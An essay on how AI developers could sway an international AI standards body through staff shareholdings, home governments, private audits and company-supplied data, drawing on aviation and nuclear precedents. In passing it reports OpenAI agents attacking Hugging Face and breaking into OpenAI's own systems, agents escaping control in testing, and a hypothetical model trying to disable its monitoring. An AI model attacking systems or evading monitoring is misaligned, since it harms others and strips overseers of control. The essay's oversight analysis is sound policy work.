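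Divestment deals with financial conflicts more cleanly than a cooling-off period does, but it can be done badly. In 2025 the investor Dustin Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his own charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could no longer profit personally, but his charity would still benefit if the shares rose. A standards body should ask for an actual sale, or for arrangements like Hogarth's if a sale is impossible.

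Strict divestment rules may also deter good candidates. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the CAISI job. Burns lost the job within days. Other researchers will probably remember this when they receive similar offers, so a body that requires staff to sell their shares should also offer them secure contracts.

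Ordinary public pay makes recruitment even harder. The IAEA's *Expert/Lecturer Technical Cooperation Programme* offers €300 to €480 a day for short expert assignments. Even at the top rate, a year of 220 working days would pay about €106,000. The ordinary federal scale in Washington stops just below $200,000. Our hypothetical drafter's shares alone are worth about 15 times that federal maximum.

A body that kept to such scales could still hire people who cared about the mission, were already wealthy or were early in their careers. To hire others, it would have to raise its pay or let someone else make up the difference. A type B arrangement would make the second option easy, since a developer could lend an engineer on full salary and the body would pay nothing. Finance ministries would probably like this, but some of the people drafting the body's rules would then depend on a developer for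 their income.

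## Governments that speak for their leading companies

Governments can vote on a standard, but observers and seconded engineers cannot. A national champion is a company whose success its home government treats as a national interest. When a national champion dislikes a draft, its government may oppose the draft too, so other delegates face an objection from a state rather than a company.

This goes further than ordinary lobbying. Suppose a reactor vendor asks its energy ministry to oppose a new rule on backup pumps. The vendor is only lobbying if the ministry weighs the request against its regulator's advice and the worries of people who live near reactors. It is a national champion if the ministry already wants it to win export orders and would look for reasons to oppose the rule without being asked. Delegates from other countries may be unable to tell which is the case.

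### One country certifies and the others rely on it

ICAO's rules give the home governments of aircraft makers a special role. The country where an airline registers an aircraft must issue a certificate of airworthiness or accept another country's. But few countries can check the design of a modern airliner from scratch, so they rely on the "state of design", the country whose authority approved the design. When a Kenyan airline buys a Boeing, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration has already done most of the checking. Registry authorities rely on the state of design's oversight "to a large extent", according to *Acceptance of applications from foreign design organisations*, a note by EASA, the EU's aviation regulator.

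In 2018 the United States asked ICAO to encourage even more reliance of this kind. The request appeared in ICAO's *Risk-Based Validation Principles* (2018), a paper for an air navigation conference that ended ten days before the first 737 MAX crash. American officials complained that registry states were increasingly doing their own detailed reviews without improving safety. They wanted guidance that would help those states give "maximum credit" to the first certification. They also pointed out that industry would save money and get products to market sooner.

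The paper doesn't show that Boeing was behind the request. Duplicate reviews do waste inspectors' time, and under the same principles the FAA would rely more on European approval of Airbus jets. But when a policy helps both safety and sales, outsiders can't easily tell which the government cares about more.

An AI standards body might copy this arrangement. For example, the American institute would test OpenAI's next model, and Kenya would accept the result. This would be practical because the home government may be the only one with access to an unreleased model. However, aviation has at least two strong authorities, the FAA and EASA, which can question each other's work. In AI, few governments besides Britain's could question an American finding, so other countries would rely more on the home government's judgment than they do in aviation.

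### Selling reactors and negotiating safety rules

In Russia, the leading nuclear company and the state are hard to separate. Rosatom, which is state-owned, builds reactors at home and abroad, and its director general, Alexey Likhachev, led the Russian delegation to the IAEA's General Conference in 2024. In his speech, Likhachev (2024) listed construction projects in Türkiye, Egypt, Bangladesh, Hungary and Iran, and announced the first export contract for a small nuclear plant, a six-unit plant for Uzbekistan. He also said Russia was helping its "Uzbek colleagues" to develop their regulatory system, so the buyer's regulator is learning partly from the seller's country.

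Likhachev again led the Russian delegation to the General Conference in 2025, according to Russia's nuclear regulator, which also attended (Rostechnadzor, 2025). Rosatom opened an exhibition stand there. The General Conference doesn't draft safety standards, so all this is evidence of mixed interests, not of influence over a text.

A dispute over a treaty's text after the Fukushima disaster gives better evidence. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty separate from the IAEA's safety standards. The amendment would have required states to design plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination, and to apply the same objectives when looking for improvements to existing plants.

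Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, describes two commercial worries about the amendment. Countries with older reactors, above all the United States, argued that upgrading them would be so expensive that many would have to close. The other worry came from reactor vendors, whose designs handle molten fuel differently in a severe accident. Westinghouse's AP1000 is meant to hold it inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 collect it outside in a "core catcher". Vendors urged their governments to make sure the new requirements would not single out their technology or favour a competitor's. Hibbs thinks this may have affected how major nuclear countries responded.

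*US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* cites diplomats who said the United States lobbied against the amendment. Russia and Canada also signalled their opposition. One American official compared the idea to putting a Ferrari engine in a Volkswagen. Under the formal rules, two-thirds of the parties could have adopted the amendment, and three-quarters would then have had to ratify it. But the parties agreed to work by consensus, so the opponents could block the amendment without winning a vote.

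In February 2015 the parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It commits states to regular safety assessments of existing plants and to "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements (IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015). Each state decides what is reasonable. The parties also asked the IAEA to consider including the declaration's technical elements in its safety standards, so a compromise between governments could enter the standards without starting in a drafting group.

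It is unclear how much the vendors mattered. Export interests alone don't easily explain Russia's position, because a design with a core catcher might have benefited from a strict rule. Russia also had many older reactors, and the cost of upgrading them seems to explain the governments' positions better than exports do. France had an old fleet too, but European countries had for years required owners to upgrade their plants, and the French regulator supported the amendment.

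Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, gave explanations that don't depend on vendors. He said that too many countries would have been unable to ratify the amendment "for domestic reasons", according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. He also called the resistance "mainly politically motivated" in Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Vendors tried to influence their governments, but we don't know whether they changed the outcome.

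### What governments want for their AI companies

The American government has been unusually open about defending its AI industry. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned CAISI, the American testing institute, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. CAISI was also to be the industry's main point of contact in government.

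Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a milder conflict of interest because it doesn't regulate anyone. But if an AI standards body accepted tests by a developer's home government, other countries would be relying on CAISI to test American companies' models, and part of CAISI's job is to protect those companies from foreign rules.

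In November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The French agency AFP reported the word as "globalist" instead of "robust" in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Someone who rejects only "globalist" regulation could still accept a strict American law, but would refuse regulation by an international body under either wording.

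Altman and Amodei both told the Security Council that they wanted international work on evaluating models. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, supported an international framework led by the United States. A government that treats a company as a national champion may defend its own idea of what the company needs, which can differ from what the company asks for in public.

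France did something similar for Mistral, a Paris start-up, during the final talks on the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mistral had argued for regulating uses of AI instead of the models, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. Germany also had a developer, Aleph Alpha. The three countries had almost half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law.

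They got part of what they wanted. The Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models but relaxed some of them for open-source models, which Mistral was then releasing. Less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed some members of the European Parliament, who had heard that lighter rules would help Europe become independent of American technology companies. A government can use its votes to support a company without getting any commitment about what the company will do later.

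China's public position is friendlier to international rules. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Such cooperation could also suit Chinese developers, which make the best open-weight models but have trouble getting American chips. A body in which China had influence might help them win foreign customers' trust. This is a guess about motives, and there is little public evidence of what Alibaba or its rivals have asked their government to say. The Chinese state also controls its developers closely, and since 2023 it has required them to register many public chatbots with the internet regulator.

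### Governments as shareholders

A government that owned part of a developer would have a direct financial interest in weak standards. Some governments already own small stakes. France's public investment bank was among Mistral's first investors, a fund owned by Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, and one owned by Qatar has invested in Anthropic.

The United States has considered going further by taking stakes in leading AI companies. In June 2026 Trump said the federal government might do so and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which also reported that Anthropic was not taking part. OpenAI had reportedly offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would share the returns with citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).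 In July Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI and the government had discussed a 5% stake. No deal appears to have followed.

Suppose OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the government held 5% of it, or $50 billion, in a fund. A standard that cut the company's value by 2% would cost the fund $1 billion. The government would have the same conflict of interest as a drafter who holds shares in Anthropic, but $1 billion is a tiny part of the federal budget. The politics would probably matter more, because if the fund paid every citizen a dividend, millions of voters would have a reason to resent a foreign committee that reduced it.

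### California against OpenAI

The United States has no single view of its leading companies, although the idea of a national champion assumes that a country has one. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026), three days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen. The suit is based on the state's public nuisance and unfair business practice laws.

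The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, that the July attack on Hugging Face was therefore foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to its lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. A court has yet to decide whether any of this broke the law.

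The federal government has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act, so a developer and its national government were on the same side in court. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

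None of this would be obvious inside an international body, because California would have no seat. Other delegates would take the federal government's view as the American view, even though California, where OpenAI is based, was suing the company. California could still influence the body from outside. A trial could make internal documents public, and delegates could then cite them against the American position.

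The US government's position may also change. Democrats take over the House of Representatives in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a leading federal AI bill, wants to keep state laws that protect people better than the bill would. A company that depends on its government's support can lose it after an election, but would keep an observer seat.

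### Could two governments block any standard?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but those two governments couldn't control AI standards by voting alone. If the body copied ICAO's 36-member Council and its two-thirds rule, opponents would need 13 votes to block a standard, and the two governments would have only two between them.

These governments could also get what they wanted by insisting on consensus, as the nuclear countries did in 2015, or by staying outside and leaving the body with few developers to regulate. If they joined and lost a vote, they could opt out of the standard, as ICAO's members can. The United States could also put pressure on other members through the supply of chips. In November it announced a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore and four other countries to obtain licences, according to Business Standard. The rule was meant to keep American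 chips out of the reach of Chinese companies, but a government whose data centres need such licences might hesitate to vote against Washington on something else.

The two governments can block a standard more easily than they can shape one, though, because they want to protect different companies. The United States might accept a strict rule on open-weight models, which would hurt Chinese developers most. China might prefer strict rules for models that companies keep on their own servers. Reactor vendors had a similar dispute over how to contain molten fuel, which ended in wording loose enough to allow every design. An AI standard that had to satisfy both governments might well be loose too, for example by requiring only "reasonable" precautions before release.

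### When governments fear their own companies

The main objection to this argument is that governments also fear what their leading companies build. A model that can break into a bank is a security problem for its home country, whoever profits from it. The American government has already used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos, and its new chip rule could cost American manufacturers some sales. Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau that enforces export laws, complained to a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that penalties for breaking those laws had been "anemic" before the current administration.

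If security officials led the delegation instead of trade officials, developers would have less influence over what it said, but that wouldn't necessarily help the standards body. A government worried about security may want to test models itself, in secret, and keep the results from rivals. It could be strict with OpenAI at home and still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine OpenAI's models, in which case the company would escape international scrutiny without having asked for it.

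Security fears are more likely to help where both governments face the same danger and neither gains by keeping quiet about it. Their narrow agreement on AI incidents fits this pattern. A standard for reporting escaped agents may therefore have better prospects than one for testing models before release, because testing could reveal what each side can do.

### What a standards body could do about it

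A standards body can't stop developers from influencing it through their home governments, because governments choose their own delegates. It also needs both American and Chinese consent. The developers' expertise matters mainly when their home government has to justify its position. If that government's own AI institute is small, officials may take their technical arguments from the developers, and most other delegates won't be able to check them.

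Outsiders can see the position a government takes but not the conversations that led to it. The standards body could require each government to name the companies it consulted before commenting on a draft. Other delegates would then know when to ask for a second opinion. They would still not know what the companies said, and a government that already wanted to protect its leading company might have consulted nobody.

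The best safeguard against this channel is opposition from other governments, which also have votes and in some cases have rival companies to defend. But governments with rival companies may not object to a rule that is too weak for everyone, so the body would also need members with no leading developer of their own. If the body let home governments test models on everyone's behalf, it could ask an institute from one of these other members to repeat the most important tests. The home government would still have to give that institute access to the model, and could refuse on security grounds.

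## Private audits and inspection delegated to companies

A company that fails to get the wording it wants in a safety standard can still influence how the standard is applied when its compliance is checked. National regulators do most of the checking but leave part of it to industry. A private audit is a safety check by a non-governmental body, often one that the industry funds or controls. Private auditors help decide what counts as meeting a standard, and governments can use their findings as evidence when they revise it.

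### Who checks, who pays and who sees the result

ICAO audits governments to check whether they have proper aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. Its auditors may visit an airline, but only to see how well the state supervises it. The IAEA sends teams, when a government invites them, to review either a regulator or a single power plant against the agency's safety standards.

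In industry peer review, companies check one another. Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. Engineers from other operators visit each plant about every four years, watch people work and give its managers their assessment. The airline association IATA has a more commercial version, in which firms it accredits check an airline against a manual that draws on ICAO's standards. An airline has to pass to be an IATA member.

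In delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff determine, on the regulator's behalf, whether the company's products comply with the rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on delegation because it has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner.

| Check | Who checks | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO oversight audit | ICAO's auditors | Member states, mostly through ICAO's budget | Everyone can see each state's scores |
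| IAEA plant review | A team that the IAEA assembles | The host country or the IAEA | The government, then usually the public unless the government objects |
| WANO peer review | Staff of other operators | Operators, through WANO | The plant and the company that runs it |
| IATA airline audit | Firms that IATA accredits | The airline | The airline, which decides who else may read the report |
| Delegated certification | The manufacturer's own staff | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the regulator |

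### Candour and secrecy in peer review

Suppose a control-room operator tells a visiting WANO reviewer that the night shift skips one step of a monthly pump test because the procedure takes too long. The operator would probably say nothing to a government inspector, who could penalise the plant. The reviewer tells only the managers, who fix the procedure, and the plant becomes safer.

Now suppose 30 other plants have the same problem. An IAEA committee revising its guide on pump tests needs to know this, but it can't read the reviewers' reports, and WANO chooses which lessons to pass on. WANO could tell the committee that the guide is impractical, and it might be right, but nobody else could check how many plants had the problem or whether other reviews contradicted this. WANO has a lot to contribute, and NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported that the IAEA had welcomed a greater role for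 it in developing safety standards.

Secrecy can also delay fixes. American nuclear power companies founded their own peer reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the US nuclear regulator learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and used its legal powers to shut the plant. Peer pressure worked much better after that. INPO took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left.

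A regulator can also see private findings and keep them secret. INPO gave the US regulator its analyses of events at nuclear plants on condition that they stayed confidential. A campaign group sued for copies, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had volunteered and would not normally publish. The regulator kept its access to the analyses, but outsiders couldn't judge how well it was using them.

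### Boeing's own inspectors

Before the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to make compliance findings for the FAA, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to these employees, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79. Boeing's staff also handled the safety assessment of MCAS, the automatic system that pushed the nose down in both crashes. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

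Official reviews disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its authorised staff. A House of Representatives committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised staff who responded had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was sound and should continue.

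In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against employees acting for the FAA, but that managers could still punish them through pay and furlough rankings.

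Delegation gives a company the most influence over safety judgements that no simple test can settle. An airliner's wing can be tested by checking that it bears one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds without breaking. But the safety of MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, depended partly on how quickly a startled crew would recognise a fault, and Boeing assumed they would do so within seconds. An AI body would have to make many judgements of this kind.

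### How outside evaluators get into AI companies

WANO's members can be frank with each other partly because most of them don't compete for the same customers. AI developers do compete, so OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks studying its next model. Developers have instead invited small outside organisations to examine their models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

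Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Evaluators have also had to rely on what a company tells them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when assessing GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading.

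In September 2026, frontier developers promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. Later that month, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to examine and the principles they should follow, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Giving a company time to fix a security hole is ordinary good practice, but by listing the areas to examine, OpenAI was also choosing which questions came first.

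On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would run pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of two of the pilots are public in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It pays no fee but covers computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no public authority is listed as a recipient.

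Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is valuable because they at least learn where evidence is missing.

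The evaluators also differ in how close they are to OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Critics say these pilots fall well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that no standards for embedded evaluations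 exist yet. It hopes the pilots will help establish best practice across the industry, so an AI standards body might inherit OpenAI's terms as the normal way to audit a developer.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had already worked under such terms that summer, when OpenAI asked it to examine how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions in detail.

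OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agreement also excluded the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. A standards committee would probably most want those two questions answered.

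METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models because it needed them to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that the model that read them came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

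The public still learned a lot from the investigation. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the team back when it found gaps in the data. The resulting report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for the one OpenAI published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A footnote in METR's report is the best direct evidence of how needing a company's consent affects an auditor. METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. METR stands by its conclusions. There is no sign that it hid a finding, and a less honest auditor would have left the footnote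 out. But outsiders can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if the law had required OpenAI to let METR in.

Readers disagreed about the report's value. In the comments under a forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader refused to call it independent "in any sense" and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Another thought it was much better than having only the company's account. Both have a point. The Safety Board can subpoena Boeing's records and publish its conclusions, and Boeing can't limit the Board's questions to a two-week period.

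### Three dismissals

Auditors also depend on a company's employees, who know which questions to ask. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, and OpenAI publicly defended its decision a week later.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR confirms that he was OpenAI's technical contact for the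 two organisations that investigated the attack. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job. The effect on audits depends only partly on who is right. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After October, an employee with something awkward to report might well decide not to contact them. Boeing's authorised staff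 had similar worries in 2016, and Congress later made it an offence for managers to interfere with such staff.

### California's proposal for independent monitors

California has come closest to giving auditors a legal right to enter. An early version of its 2025 law on frontier AI required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In 2026 the state passed two laws on auditing. One requires the state, by January 2028, to certify independent organisations that can verify AI models. The other sets up a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence.

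The state government went further in November, when *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations under which the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Oversight at every stage more or less requires monitors inside the company, since outsiders can't observe a training run. A bill reported in early December, the Assure Act, would station third-party auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

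None of this is law yet, and Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The federal government may also challenge any resulting law, as it has challenged other state AI laws. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so the state could subject most of the leading American developers to independent monitoring. An international body could then ask to see the monitors' findings.

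### Would audits be a stronger channel in AI?

Evaluators depend on the consent of the AI developers they study. A developer that dislikes an evaluator can decline to invite it back, and the evaluator has few other frontier developers to study. A firm that audits airlines for IATA can lose one client and still have plenty of others. Government inspectors can also board an airline's aircraft without its consent, so a lenient private audit isn't the only check on the airline. In most countries, no official has that power over a frontier model.

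The second part is method. Suppose an auditor finds that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 4 of 1,000 test runs. No standard specifies how many failures are too many or what the runs should contain. The developer replies that the scenarios were unrealistic and that the model would never behave this way with real customers. To respond, the auditor may need the developer's researchers to explain how they trained the model. If those researchers persuade the auditor to drop half of the runs, including three of the four failures, the published rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. Each step may be reasonable, but the developer has helped design the test used to judge its model.

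If such audits became evidence for an international standard, the committee would see only the 0.2%. The IAEA committee likewise can't read WANO's reports, but it could ask regulators who had done their own inspections of the plants.

Only the second part of this argument concerns expertise. Developers control access because they own the models, and they would still control it if every university could train equally good ones. Legislators could therefore address the need for developers' consent quite quickly if they wanted to. Agreeing on test methods will take longer, and developers' knowledge will give them an advantage until then.

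Voluntary access also hasn't made evaluators deferential to developers. In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that it alarmed people in the field about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and that some of these people called for new regulation. Evaluators depend on their reputations, and one that regularly cleared dangerous models would soon have little to offer a developer that wanted credible approval.

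### Taking the choice of auditor away from developers

The most important remedy is a legal right of access. A standard could require member states to create one, much as ICAO's standards require them to have inspectors with the right to examine aircraft. The right should cover internal models, training records and private interviews with staff, and the law should protect employees who speak. Otherwise a developer could comply by giving access only to what matters least.

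Funding is an easier problem to solve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A plant's owner pays for the inspectors but can't choose them, and the regulator reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. AI developers could pay similar fees into a shared pool. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's $50 billion of computing costs in 2026 would raise $50 million, enough to buy 125 times the credits that METR used at OpenAI.

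There is good evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with factories that had to hire private pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke; the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

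The result may not carry over fully to AI. An inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but when two evaluators disagree about a model, they may simply have used different tests. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pooled fee would have achieved without the repeat measurements. An AI body would do best to copy all the changes together and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests under the same conditions. It should also leave the choice of auditors to a public authority, because an industry-run authority that certified them could exclude the strictest.

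Compulsory audits might make developers' staff more guarded, as the skipped pump test suggests. The body could reduce this problem by letting auditors keep their sources' names confidential while requiring them to report every serious finding. It could also ask for the unredacted reports that evaluators already write. Transluce's unredacted reports will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation. Also sending them to a public authority would take almost no extra work, but OpenAI would have to agree or a government would have to require it.

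## Dependence on company data

The people who write a standard need figures from every company, year after year, and often only the companies have them. This reliance, called data dependence, lets a company influence a limit by choosing which figures to supply, without having to argue for that limit.

A rule-maker needs the skill to interpret data as well as access to them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could damage the fuel at another plant, but the company didn't pass the warning on to its other customers. In March 1979, the operators of another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island, who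 hadn't received the warning, made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. The US nuclear regulator had known about the Ohio event since 1977 but had failed to see what it meant.

A disclosure law can supply missing data, but a rule-maker also needs trained staff to interpret them. An AI standards body might start without such a law or such staff.

### How manufacturers' figures reach an aircraft limit

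In 2022, ICAO's environmental committee (CAEP) began a joint review of its limits on aircraft noise and carbon dioxide (CO2). According to ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026), working groups first collected the fuel efficiency and noise level of each relevant aircraft type, using public certification databases, manufacturers' confidential data and, where necessary, secondary sources. They then drew up a grid of possible limits, and manufacturers told them how each type could respond to each limit, for example with a better engine or wing.

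After seeing these answers, the groups settled on seven possible CO2 limits and five noise limits for new designs, and six CO2 limits for types already in production. Computer models projected the world's fleet to 2050 and estimated the emissions, noise and costs. Manufacturers' answers therefore affected which limits the committee considered and how good each one looked.

Manufacturers' data could make a strict limit look worse than a loose one. In one of the two fleet models, if manufacturers couldn't modify any aircraft in a size class to meet a limit, that class kept its old aircraft. Owen (2025), in *Emissions Technical*, reports that under this model the strictest CO2 limit saved less than some looser ones. The other model replaced the missing aircraft with larger ones, which made strict limits look very effective. A manufacturer that understated what it could build might therefore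 have pushed the results in either direction, though there is no sign that any did so on purpose.

Even the public databases depend on manufacturers, who choose whether to submit an aircraft to ICAO's CO2 database. The authority that certified the aircraft does check that the submitted figures match the approved ones. ICAO's databank of engine emissions also relies on voluntary submissions and covers only engines that have entered production.

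### A limit that most new aircraft already met

CAEP agreed the first CO2 standard for aircraft in 2016. An aircraft's score is the fuel it burns per kilometre in cruise, averaged over three weights and divided by a measure of cabin floor area raised to the power of 0.24. The limit is higher for heavier aircraft. The standard has covered new designs since 2020, and from 2028 a limit about 4% looser will cover every newly built aircraft, including those of older designs.

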